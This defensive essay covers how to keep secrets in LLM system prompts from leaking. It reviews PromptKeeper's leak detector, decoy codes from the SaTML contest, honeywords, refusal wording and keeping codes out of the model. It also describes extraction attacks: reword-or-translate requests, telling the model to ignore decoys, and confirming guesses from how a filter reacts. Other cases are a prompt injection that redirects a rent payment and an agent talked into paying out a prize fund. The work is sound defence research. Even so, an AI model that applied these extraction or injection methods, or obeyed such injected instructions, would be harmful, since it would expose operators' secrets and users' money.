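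Fixed replacements can score very well in tests that measure only extraction. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested a filter that returns a fixed sentence whenever a reply contains the whole system prompt or a long enough run of words from it. With one collection of prompts on GPT-4, the filter cut the success rate of their best attack from 98.5% to zero. It did worse in other tests, including one on Llama-3 where an attack still succeeded 32% of the time. Even where the filter stopped every extraction, an attacker could have confirmed the prompt one guessed passage at a time by watching for the fixed sentence.

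Regeneration hides a match only if the second reply comes from a model that doesn't have the secret. If the service keeps the real prompt and retries until the filter finds nothing, it can never return K7M2QX, and the missing code confirms the guess. The service must also return the second reply without checking it for the code, because the filter would block a reply that repeats the code the user typed.

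### Why repeating the user's guess gives nothing away

If the defence prints the secret on the user's screen, the copy gives her nothing new, because she typed the string herself. She still doesn't know whether the string is right, and she cannot learn that from a reply she would also have received for a wrong guess. The second reply depends only on her message, the substitute prompt and chance, none of which involves the secret.

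Letting the secret through whenever it already appears in the user's message would avoid a second generation, but it is unsafe. The user could paste in 64 candidates and ask for the one that matches the model's instructions. The model might then print the right one, and the filter would let it pass because the user had supplied it. The model's choice would reveal which candidate was the secret. Regeneration prevents this leak as well, because a model without the secret has no basis for that choice.

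Testers need to allow for this when they score a defence, because a program that counts every appearance of the secret as a leak would mark as a failure the one response in the table that hides a match.

### How PromptKeeper detects a leak

PromptKeeper (Jiang et al., 2025) uses regeneration to protect a whole system prompt. A model can reveal the prompt in paraphrase or translation, so an exact-match check would miss many leaks. PromptKeeper instead looks for leaks by measuring how predictable a reply was.

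As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The mean log-likelihood of a reply *r* with *n* tokens is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

*M*(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σ log P(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *p*, *q*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *p* is the system prompt and *q* is the user's message. A model that is copying its prompt can usually predict the next word with near certainty, so *M* is close to zero. When it composes freely, many words are plausible at each step and *M* is lower.

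The operator prepares the test in advance by collecting the scores of two sets of sample replies. To get replies that leak, Jiang and colleagues gave the model the real prompt and used requests, in several languages, to repeat its instructions. To get replies that could not leak, they took the prompt away and had the model write example questions. They then fitted a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to each set of scores. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two curves explain the score of a new reply:

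*Λ* = *f*<sub>leak</sub>(*M*) / *f*<sub>clean</sub>(*M*).

PromptKeeper assumes that a reply leaks unless *Λ* falls below a cutoff *c*, which the operator sets so that

P(*Λ* < *c* | the reply leaks) = *α*.

The tolerance level *α* is the share of leaking replies that the operator is prepared to miss. Jiang and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of the same score that misses 5% of leaks clears more clean replies. This holds only if the two curves are accurate.

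Suppose, for illustration, that leaking replies score −0.1 on average, clean replies score −0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15. A new reply that scores −0.2 is 28 times as likely under the leaking distribution, so PromptKeeper discards it. With *α* = 0.05, the cutoff is a score of about −0.35, and the test wrongly discards about 5% of clean replies. If clean replies in the live service have twice the standard deviation of the samples, the same cutoff discards about 20% of them.

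A tolerance of *α* = 5% may be too high against a patient attacker. If each of 20 extraction attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting past the test, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the test may catch every reply to one kind of request and miss most replies to another. Lowering *α* catches more leaks but discards more good replies.

### The dummy prompt

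When the test detects a leak, PromptKeeper sends the user's message to the model again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. The dummy contains only general instructions that a model would follow anyway. To make one, Jiang and colleagues asked the model to draft a system prompt for a general chatbot, then paraphrased the draft by hand to match the real prompt's length. They also kept the language the same, so that the form of the prompt would not affect the reply.

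A demonstration of the benefit used an assistant that drafts emails and has a hidden limit of 100 words. To find the limit, an imagined attacker tells the assistant to state that it drafts at most a certain number of words, and tries different numbers from 20 to 200.

At every tolerance level tested, a version of PromptKeeper that blocked leaking replies returned nothing when the guess was near the true value of 100 and repeated the sentence when the guess was further away. This makes the search easier, because an attacker can try widely spaced numbers until one gets no reply, then try numbers near it. The full version, with regeneration, repeated the sentence for every guess, including those close to 100.

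Regeneration also makes the detector's mistakes matter less for this attack. The detector may give right and wrong guesses similar scores, because any faithful copy of a user's words is easy to predict from her message. If the blocking version misses a right guess on some attempts, the attacker can try again, whereas if the full version misses one, the user receives the original copy, which looks the same as a regenerated one.

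The demonstration used one prompt and one kind of secret, and measured only whether the assistant repeated the sentence. It shows that regeneration can work, but not how well regeneration would hide a random code or whether an attacker could detect the second generation in some other way.

### The extraction results

In the main experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave two open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, 79 real system prompts from the GPT Store, OpenAI's marketplace for customised chatbots. They then tried to extract the prompts from each model with 16 kinds of request. They compared the replies with the true prompts by cosine similarity, which turns two texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. The highest possible score was 100.

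On Llama, the average similarity was 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. The score was 73.2 when the model had no system prompt to leak. Unrelated English text evidently scores about 73 on this scale, so PromptKeeper removed almost all the measurable gain from these attacks. Adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt only lowered the score to 90.0. Regenerating replies that scored too close to the prompt on a simpler similarity measure lowered it to 78.7. An attacker could get round that measure by asking for the prompt in French, because it used a comparison model trained mainly on English.

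A few replies can still leak parts of the prompt even when the average is this close to the baseline. On BLEU, a score based on shared phrases, PromptKeeper averaged 1.2 and the model without a prompt averaged 0.3. The scores varied about ten times as much with PromptKeeper, which suggests that a few replies contained recognisable pieces of the prompt.

The defence did less well against an attack that used innocent-looking questions. The researchers collected 64 answers to requests such as asking the chatbot to describe itself or suggest questions it could answer, and a small trained model reconstructed the prompt from them. On Llama, the defence reduced the reconstruction's similarity to the real prompt from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for no prompt. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a chatbot that follows its instructions reveals something about them in every answer. Jiang and colleagues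 accept that the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. A short code is much less of a problem, since few ordinary answers need to depend on it.

### Where regeneration can still be noticed

PromptKeeper regenerates a reply only when it detects a leak, which Jiang and colleagues consider an advantage because most users never have to wait for a second reply. But this also means the delay can reveal a match. An operator could avoid this by generating both replies to every request at the same time and always waiting for the slower one, which would take roughly twice as much computation.

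For services that display a reply as the model writes it, Jiang and colleagues propose testing the unfinished text repeatedly and switching to the dummy prompt as soon as the test detects a leak. The model then continues from the words it has already written. This avoids generating a second reply from the start, but there may be a short pause at the switch, and any text already on the screen stays there.

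The dummy prompt can also change the chatbot's behaviour. For example, a travel assistant might end every reply with the company's slogan. If it copies R4T9BW and adds the slogan, but copies K7M2QX without it, the missing slogan confirms that K7M2QX was the right guess. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated reply may follow the original instructions less closely. Their experiment with the word limit would not have revealed this problem, because the model had only one sentence to repeat.

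An operator guarding a single code can largely avoid the change of role by using the real prompt as the dummy, with a random string in place of the code. The second reply then comes from the distribution *Q* defined above, since it is what the service would have written if its secret had been different. The operator can also use an exact-match check instead of the likelihood test to catch an echoed code and trigger the regeneration. This makes the method possible with closed models, whose providers often don't supply the token probabilities that PromptKeeper needs. Disguised copies of the code would still get past the check.

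Even this version fails if the model itself refuses to copy its secret. Unless the refusal contains the code, the exact-match check finds no match and lets the refusal through. The operator therefore has to test the model's behaviour as well as the filter's.

Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They expect it to work on larger models but did not check. The method also assumes a fixed system prompt. If the prompt changes with each request, for instance because the service adds search results, the operator would have to re-estimate both curves each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest preparing the curves in advance for a limited set of templates, or using a smaller model to approximate the scores.

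### An independent test of PromptKeeper

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, ran PromptKeeper's official code with its default settings and got much weaker results. Their benchmark contains 50 system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each model and about 5,000 ordinary requests. GPT-4.1 scored each defence from 1 to 10 on how much of the prompt it revealed and on how useful the replies to ordinary requests were. The table lists leakage first (lower is better), then usefulness (higher is better).

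| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 / 7.11 | 6.20 / 7.21 | 5.25 / 6.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

PromptKeeper roughly halved leakage on two of the models but made their replies much less useful. On Llama-3.1 8B, leakage was almost as high as with a plain instruction. Jiang and colleagues had found almost no leakage on the same model, even with prompts from a public collection that Yang and colleagues also drew on, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues' newer benchmark includes a wider range of attacks, some of them optimised by a program, and scores leakage differently.

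Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to false alarms, each of which replaces a good reply with a generic one. Their prompts call for open-ended answers, whose likelihood scores vary more than PromptKeeper assumes. This extra variation causes more false alarms, as in the invented example, where doubling the variation raised the rate from 5% to 20%. They did not test whether users could confirm guesses, so their results are stronger evidence against PromptKeeper's detector than against regeneration.

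The paper also proposes AREA, which adds a short string of trained numerical values after the defensive instruction to increase the model's attention to it. The model then answers extraction attempts with a refusal that the operator chose in advance. AREA leaked less than PromptKeeper and kept replies more useful, but its fixed refusal could bring the side channel back if the model gave it only when a guess was right. The paper does not test this either.

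A monitor with no access to the secret avoids this problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) proposes AdvGuard, which checks a user's requests for signs of extraction without access to the protected prompt or the model's replies. It would therefore make the same decision about the same requests whatever the secret was, but it also cannot detect when a reply contains the secret.

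### Replies that never trigger the filter

The design goal covers every reply, including those in which no filter finds anything. The random-number experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who had the model's parameters, show how hard that goal is to meet in full. From a single list of ten numbers, they could tell which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, 77% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Changing what the service returns on a match cannot prevent this leak, because there is no match. They list PromptKeeper, which they did not run, among the defences that look for disclosed content, but this leak can occur without any.

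Stricter instructions reduced the leak without stopping it. Telling the model to act as if no password existed lowered the accuracy to 50%, and warning it of an audit for leaks lowered it to 44%. Adding random noise to the probabilities of number tokens worked better. The researchers recovered four of six PINs exactly without noise and none at the higher noise level. But that level also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 24%. Six PINs are also too few to show that noise is reliable, and the noisy runs used a less precise version of the model. The leak depended on varied output. The researchers found no usable trace of the PIN in lists of numbers from 1 to 10, which hardly differed from one another.

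### Decoys in the SaTML contest

Decoys leave a match visible but make it less informative. If the filter treats the real code and its decoys alike, a match does not show which string is real. All three winning defence teams in the SaTML contest put decoys in their prompts. RSLLM told its model to give out a false code whenever the conversation turned to secrets. WreckTheLine listed five false codes, each presented as a correction of the one before.

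How much this protects the secret depends on how many guesses the attacker has left. With *d* decoys and *m* permitted guesses, someone who has found all the strings but cannot tell them apart succeeds with probability

*m*/(*d* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The contest's ten guesses were more than enough to cover WreckTheLine's six strings. Keeping an attacker's chance down to 5% would have taken 199 decoys, far more than would fit in the 512 characters that each team had for its prompt. With a single guess, 19 decoys would be enough.

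An operator can avoid the length limit by putting the decoys only in the filter's list and not in the model's prompt. But a decoy can hide a match only if it is one of the attacker's candidates. Suppose she has extracted K7M2QX and R4T9BW and wants to know which is real. If R4T9BW is a decoy, both trigger the filter and she can't tell which is real. If the model invented R4T9BW, only K7M2QX triggers the filter, and she can be almost certain that it is the secret. With 199 random decoys among 2.2 billion possible codes, an invented code has about a one in 11 million chance of being a decoy. Decoys in the prompt are more likely to be among her candidates, because the model may output them.

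Attackers in the contest got past decoys that never changed. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, one successful team noticed that certain codes came back however it worded the request, and concluded that they were false. It then told the model to ignore them, and repeated the process until the real code appeared. Another winning team also told models to ignore false codes it had already extracted. The contest made decoys easier to spot, because in the practice phase the real secret varied while the decoys stayed the same. The real code and the decoys need to change together, since a live service could make the opposite mistake by changing its decoys every day and keeping the same secret for months.

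The real code's position in the prompt can also give it away. The organisers' template stated the real code before any text the team had written, so an attacker could ask for the first code in the prompt. Hestia anticipated this and labelled one of its decoys as the first secret. Operators who write the whole prompt themselves can put the real code at a random place in the list.

The contest does not show how much the decoys contributed, because the winners combined them with filters and other instructions. Yang and colleagues tested a decoy on its own by adding a conspicuous false instruction for attackers to find, and it offered little protection. Leakage was higher than with an ordinary defensive instruction on two of the three models and slightly lower on the third. Decoys are usually meant to mislead a person, but the benchmark measured only how much of the real prompt leaked.

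### What honeywords add

Decoys work better when using one has consequences. The best-known version in password security is *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013), which addresses the theft of a website's file of hashed passwords. A thief who recovers the original passwords by guessing can log in as their owners without being noticed.

"Honeywords: Making Password-Cracking Detectable" proposes storing 20 passwords for each user, 19 of which are false passwords called honeywords. The website doesn't record which one is real. A separate, well-protected computer called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password in each user's list. When someone logs in with a password on the list, the website sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if it doesn't match the real password's position. The alarm can lock the account, or silently alert an administrator while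 the login appears to proceed.

If the honeywords are indistinguishable from real passwords, a thief who has recovered all 20 candidates has a 5% chance of choosing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Even without the alarm, locking the account after five failed attempts, as many systems do, would stop the thief 75% of the time. Juels and Rivest call a method of generating honeywords "flat" when the thief's best strategy is no better than choosing at random. They argue that even much less convincing honeywords would be useful, since a 25% chance of catching each attempt could be enough to expose a large theft.

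An operator could apply the same idea to a code in a system prompt. If the code unlocks a discount, the shop's checkout can raise an alarm and block any customer who enters a decoy. With five decoys and a block after the first mistake, the attacker's chance of success falls from certainty to one in six. The chatbot's filter must still react to all six codes alike. Otherwise the attacker can use the chatbot to find the real code without risking a decoy at the checkout.

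Convincing decoys are easy to make for random codes, because the same random generator can produce the real code and the decoys, but they are much harder to make for anything a person has written. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018) notes that Juels and Rivest gave only informal arguments that their generation methods were secure. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) proves that flatness is equivalent to total variation, the same distance that measures whether a reply confirms a guess. In its experiments, a program usually needed millions of sample passwords, and often tens of millions, to bring the distance between real and false passwords below 0.1. An operator with one confidential system prompt has far less material for making believable decoys.

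*Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform had adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research. The reasons it gives include the lack of a standard way to add honeywords to existing login systems and the risk of false alarms when a user mistypes a password. Random decoy codes largely avoid such false alarms, since a customer is very unlikely to type one by accident unless it closely resembles the real code.

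Chatbots lack a protection that honeywords have. The website that stores the 20 passwords cannot reveal which is real, because only the honeychecker stores that information. A model that has to use the real code must be able to distinguish it from the decoys, so a persuasive user may get the model to reveal it.

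## Deciding how much a refusal explains

Regenerating a response can hide a match in a conversation, but some systems have to refuse visibly. A login page must reject a wrong password, and a software agent that stops a payment must report that no money moved. An honest user needs to know what went wrong to fix it, but an attacker can use the same message to plan the next attempt.

### Login pages that reveal who has an account

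Suppose a website shows "unknown user" when no account has the name someone typed, and "wrong password" when the account exists but the password is incorrect. These messages help customers who have mistyped something, but they also let a stranger find out who has an account by submitting names with any password. This is called account enumeration. It can expose someone who uses a dating or gambling site, and it gives a password guesser a list of real accounts to attack.

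The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, calls this an "observable response discrepancy". Its entry, MITRE's *CWE-204*, covers any product whose responses differ in a way that reveals its internal state to outsiders. A filter that blanks only replies containing a secret also fits that definition. For login pages, the entry recommends showing the same message for a wrong username and a wrong password, such as "incorrect username or password".

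OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* gives the same advice and extends it to forms for registering or resetting a password. It also warns that generic messages can confuse honest users, who may give up on the site after several attempts. If that is unacceptable, it suggests adding a test that is hard for automated programs to pass.

Many sites still choose the more helpful messages. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, Al Roomi and Li collected login errors from about 31,200 sites and found that 19% revealed whether an account existed. The figure was 26.7% among sites in the top 10,000, although they could test only 172 of those. They suspect that larger sites care more about giving users feedback.

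The most common revealing message was the default in WordPress, a popular program for building websites. A WordPress developer had closed an early complaint about its login errors, saying they deliberately balanced security and user friendliness. Years later, a user called d0rkpress reported the two messages again in *Security problem*, calling them a "Login Oracle".

A site can sometimes explain a refusal without helping an attacker by sending the explanation where only the honest user can read it. Eesmaa (2025), in *Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services*, tested 55 services and found that at least one form on each revealed whether an account existed. Eesmaa recommends that registration and password reset forms show everyone the same message, telling them to check their email. The email explains whether the address has an account and what to do next. The site should respond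 before it looks up the address, so that the response time can't depend on the result.

This doesn't work for usernames that people choose themselves, because nobody can prove that they own an unclaimed name, so the site has to say which names are taken. Messaging services have a similar problem, since they tell users which of their contacts have accounts. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, submitted 63 billion possible phone numbers from a single server and found 3.5 billion accounts, or about one for every 18 numbers. Better wording could not have prevented this, because the feature is meant to reveal whether a number has an account. WhatsApp has since fixed its limits on such queries.

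### Why a generic message does less for a secret

A login page can show the same message for a wrong username and a wrong password, because both make the login fail. A chatbot that refuses only when a user guesses the right code has just one reason to refuse, so even its vaguest refusal confirms the guess.

A generic refusal message protects the secret better when the service might have refused for another reason. If the request also contained an insult, the user can't tell whether the insult or the code caused the refusal. An attacker can avoid this doubt by asking the service to copy something harmless.

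Vague wording can still limit what a refusal reveals. If an attacker puts 20 candidates in one request, a refusal that names the correct one saves her up to five further requests, which she would otherwise need to find it by halving the list.

### Testing refusals against an attacker who reads them

The most direct evidence on how much a refusal should explain comes from software agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or a payment system. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that check each action before the agent carries it out. When a guardrail rejects an action, both the agent and the attacker can read the rejection message.

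In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects the change. There are three kinds of message it could send:

- A fixed sentence saying that the request can't be completed protects the money, but the agent abandons the rent increase as well.
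- An explanation that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records tells the attacker what to forge.
- A reminder of the previous payment, with a note that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient, lets the agent correct its mistake. It gives the attacker no condition that she could meet with a false claim.

FORK is a method for learning to write the last kind. Man and colleagues set a guardrail against an attacking model on 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair had an honest goal and a harmful one in the same setting. The attacker read every rejection and adapted over five attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 played the attacker, and it also studied what had worked and revised both sides' written instructions. The method changed only these instructions and did not retrain any model.

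The comparison between versions of the guardrail used a benchmark of 474 scenarios in which an agent serves a genuine user while an attacker tampers with what the agent reads. The agent ran on Qwen3-Next-80B and the guardrail on the smaller Qwen3-32B. Each scenario allowed five attempts and counted as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack |
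|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Silent (one fixed message) | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations with hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanations with learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The hand-written rules sensibly required the guardrail to describe a problem that others could check, conceal how it had detected the problem, and avoid offering a fix that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim. Attacks still succeeded nine percentage points more often than with the fixed message, while honest tasks succeeded only 1.5 points more often. With 474 scenarios, chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point difference, but it could easily explain the 0.8-point difference between the silent guardrail and the learned one.

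The learned version's completion rate on honest tasks was 9.8 points higher than the silent one's, but that gain can't all be attributed to the messages, because FORK also learned when to reject an action. Man and colleagues separated the two effects in another test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. When they added the learned decisions but kept the fixed message, honest completion fell from 64.0% to 60.1%. Adding the learned messages raised it to 86.1%, and attack success stayed between 22% and 23% throughout. This is better evidence that a well-chosen explanation can help honest users without helping attackers.

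The training seems to work only if the attacker can read the refusals. When Man and colleagues hid them from the attacker during training, the resulting guardrail let 39.5% of attacks through, about the same as with hand-written rules. Each version was trained only once, though, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

These experiments counted hijacked actions, such as payments to the wrong account, rather than confirmed secrets, so they support caution about explanations only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker redirecting a payment can already see whether it went through, so a silent refusal tells her nothing new. Someone guessing a code, however, learns from the refusal itself whether she guessed right. In that case, silence still leaks information, though it is safer than an explanation.

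One of FORK's learned rules deals with guessing. If a rejection depends on a confidential list, such as approved payment destinations, the guardrail is allowed to disclose that the user's destination is not on the list. It must not name or count the entries, or comment on other candidates, because a series of denials could reveal the whole list. An attacker can still check one destination per request. That may be unavoidable for an agent that has to accept or reject each destination, but a chatbot guarding a code doesn't need to comment on guesses.

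### When stopping reveals the secret

A system can leak a secret by stopping, even if no filter searches for that secret. CaMeL, a defence for software agents, tracks where each piece of data came from. One model plans the work from the user's request without reading untrusted text. A second model reads that text but can't use tools. The program that runs the plan checks each tool call against a policy before allowing it.

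Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a plan that emails an outsider only if an account balance is above some threshold. The email would reveal that the balance is above the threshold, so CaMeL blocks it. If the balance is below the threshold, there is no email to block and the run finishes normally. Anyone who can see whether the policy stopped the run therefore still learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

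A single run leaks one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate. The leak becomes serious when an attacker can repeat the run with a different condition each time. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's tracking operates inside an ordinary loop that retries failed attempts, but does not cover the loop itself. An attacker could use the retries to recover the whole secret one bit at a time. If each run showed whether a four-digit PIN was above a chosen number, 14 runs would be enough, compared with up to 9,999 checks of individual PINs.

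The LLMbda system comes with a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot influence public results. As is usual for such proofs, it does not rule out leaks in which a secret determines whether the program finishes.

Errors that depend on a secret can leak one bit of information in the same way. Tallam and Miller suggest that the program return the error as ordinary data and continue, following the same steps and taking the same time as it would after a success. They did not test this, and it would fail if the program later showed the error to the user, who would then learn the same bit.

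Honest users can run into these stops often. In Garby and colleagues' tests on banking tasks, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness. Operators will therefore face pressure to explain each stop, and the explanation may reveal more than the stop did.

### Rules for wording

Suppose a service has to refuse an echo request that contains K7M2QX and several wrong codes. The table shows how much information each of four possible messages would add to the refusal itself.

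| Message | What the wording adds |
|---|---|
| "I can't repeat K7M2QX because it is confidential." | Which string is right |
| "Your message contains protected information." | That one of the strings is right |
| "I can't comment on guesses about the code." | That a code exists, and that the refusal concerns it |
| "I can't complete this request." | Nothing |

A refusal should never name the matched item, quote it or show where it was. Operators can break this rule by accident if they pass a filter's raw output to the user. According to AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*, the word filter in Amazon's guardrail service always includes the match in its report.

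The message should also never say that a match occurred. The safest choice is one fixed sentence for every refusal, including those for insults and banned topics. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a setting that shows the same message whether the guardrail blocked the user's prompt or the model's reply. Letting a model write the refusal is riskier because the model may give the reason, as MiMo did when it mentioned an overlap with confidential information. If a model has to write the message, the operator should not tell it why the filter acted.

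Operators can still help honest users, as long as the help doesn't depend on the reason for the refusal. Every refusal could link to the same page listing what the service declines to do, or to a support desk, which OWASP suggests for critical applications. Support staff need to follow the same rules, because telling a user that a particular string set off the secret filter confirms the guess.

The details of a refusal belong in a private log. For each rejection, FORK's guardrail writes a note for the operator, which may include confidential facts, and a separate message that the user and the attacker can see. MITRE warns developers to consider what would happen if attackers read the logs, and never to store passwords there. A log entry can give the time, identify the conversation and use a label such as "secret 3" in place of the code. If the log also keeps the user's message, it will contain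 the guessed code next to a record of the match, so the operator has to guard the log as carefully as the secret.

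## Limiting guesses and moving the secret out of the model

Even if a refusal is carefully worded, the model's behaviour can still confirm a guess, for example through a short delay or by being less likely to copy its own code. The operator can avoid most of the danger by keeping the secret away from the model. If that isn't possible, they can limit how many guesses an attacker can check and how long a confirmed guess stays useful.

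The choice depends on what the model does with the secret. A model can help someone who has entered the correct password without having the password itself, and it can answer questions from a database without having the database key, but it has to receive instructions in order to follow them.

### Checking a code outside the model

Take a shop whose chatbot offers a discount to customers with the code K7M2QX. The simplest design puts the code in the system prompt and tells the model to give the discount to anyone who quotes it. A safer design leaves the decision to an ordinary program:

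1. The customer types the code into a separate box, which sends it to the program and not to the model.
2. The program adds the attempt to the customer's count, and rejects it unchecked if she is over the limit. If it waited for the result before counting, an attacker could send hundreds of guesses at once and have them all checked before the first failure registered.
3. The program compares the whole code with the real one and takes the same time wherever they differ. This constant-time comparison prevents an attacker from using small delays to find the code one character at a time.
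4. The program logs the result and tells the model only what it may do next, such as offer this customer 10% off.
5. The checkout applies the discount only if the program has approved it. Otherwise, a customer could skip the code and persuade the model that she had already entered it.

A model can't reveal a code it doesn't have. The program that checks the code still confirms whether a guess is right, as a login page does, but the operator can limit how many guesses it answers.

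Some products need customers to type codes in the chat, so the model has to pass them to the program. The operator should count the codes the program checks rather than messages, because a customer could ask the model to try 200 codes in one message.

Keys that only the system uses are easier to protect. When the model requests the status of an order, the program can add the database key as it sends the query. Users never submit guesses at the key, so no check can confirm one. The key should still allow only the operations the chatbot needs, because a user may get the model to misuse the database.

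Once the code is out of the prompt and the operator has made sure that it can't reach the model some other way, the operator should also remove it from the output filter. By that point, apart from an extremely unlikely coincidence, the model can print the code only if a user has supplied it. The filter therefore has nothing left to protect, but it could still confirm guesses. Other routes to the model could include retrieved documents and tool descriptions, which SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* counts among the hidden text that users may uncover, and error messages from the checking program.

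### OWASP's advice on system prompts

OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or to rely on it for security. It recommends four measures:

- Keep sensitive data in systems that the model cannot access directly.
- Avoid relying on the prompt to control behaviour that matters.
- Use an independent system to inspect the model's replies.
- Enforce permissions outside the model, with fixed rules that someone can audit. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, use several agents and give each only the access it needs.

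An operator who has already moved the secret out can inspect replies for other purposes without confirming guesses.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions. The operator should therefore restrict what the model may do and where its output can go.

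### Evidence from 363 models

The audit by Serpa and colleagues is the broadest evidence for this advice. They took their models from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026. They could test 346 of the 363 models, and 296 of those (86%) disclosed the code. Most of the successful attacks were simple. In 183 cases, the model printed the code after a single message asking it to translate or reword its instructions.

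The audit doesn't show how many real products would leak. The catalogue includes many old and specialised models, and the researchers did not weight the results by usage. They tested only one random code, with no stated purpose. A researcher also steered the attacking agent, especially against the last 50 models, although it extracted the code from 59 models while running alone for about five and a half hours. The researchers did not test output filters or any other added defence.

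The 50 models that held out may still fail against other attacks, and one of them, MiMo v2.6 Pro, leaked a fragment in the echo test.

Serpa and colleagues recommend that operators keep anything they would not want exposed out of the system prompt, however strong the prompt's instructions to protect it. They also recommend enforcing important behaviour outside the model by filtering replies, monitoring conversations and running fixed checks before consequential actions. Finally, they advise against relying solely on a language model for important decisions, because the material it reviews may contain instructions that change its judgement.

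The researchers' software partly followed the advice to keep secrets away from models. The attacking agent needed to know whether an attack had worked, but not the code itself, so the software replaced the code with a placeholder and reported success or failure. However, the researchers kept the code in a folder with a note telling agents not to open it, and checked the transcripts afterwards. An operator should block access to such a folder instead of relying on a note.

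### Rules that the model has to know

Instructions are harder to move because they shape what the model writes, and they are also hard to hide. OWASP warns that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a chatbot's rules by using it and watching the results. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports that replies can contain statistical traces of hidden text even when the model never quotes it. A study that Serpa and colleagues cite found that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

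Even if a rule has to be in the model's prompt, another program can often enforce it. In OWASP's banking example, the prompt states that a customer can transfer up to $5,000 a day. If the payment system rejects transfers over that limit, a customer who discovers it gains little. If only the model enforces the limit, she may be able to write a message that gets the model to allow a larger transfer.

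Serpa and colleagues recount two cases in which people did this. In 2023, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and called the offer legally binding. In a public contest in 2024, an AI agent guarded a prize fund under a single rule, never to transfer the money. After 481 failed attempts by 195 people, someone persuaded it to pay out all $47,000. A minimum price in the sales software would have stopped the first deal, and a payment system that refused all transfers would have protected the prize money.

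A program that enforces a hidden rule can still reveal the rule through its decisions. Suppose a sales program accepts any offer at or above a secret minimum between $20,000 and $30,000. If offers aren't binding, a buyer can find the minimum to the dollar in at most 14 offers by starting in the middle and halving the range with each answer. After three offers, about 1,250 possible prices would remain, so a strict limit on offers protects this kind of secret much better than it protects a PIN on a short list of candidates.

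### Making a code long enough

If a code has to stay in the prompt, perhaps because an older product can't call a separate program, the operator should make it long and random. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimate that a password is probably safe from guessing through a login page if it can withstand a million attempts. The table shows what 100 and a million checks would achieve against three kinds of secret, using the earlier formula for random guessing.

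| What the attacker faces | Possible values | Chance after 100 checks | Chance after a million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 16-character code | 62<sup>16</sup>, or about 4.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 in 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 in 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Random four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| List of 64 candidates that includes the secret | 64 | Certain | Certain |

At one check per second, a million checks take less than 12 days.

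A long code is no harder to extract than a short one. Florêncio and colleagues point out that making passwords harder to guess is wasted effort if a site stores them in readable form, because anyone who steals the file can read them. A code in a system prompt has the same weakness if a user can get the model to print it.

### Limiting failed attempts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets limits for logging in to government services. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one login method on one account. The service must then disable that method until the user registers it again. Agencies may set a lower limit. An attacker who makes 100 different guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

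Some of the other rules address leaks that also affect chatbots:

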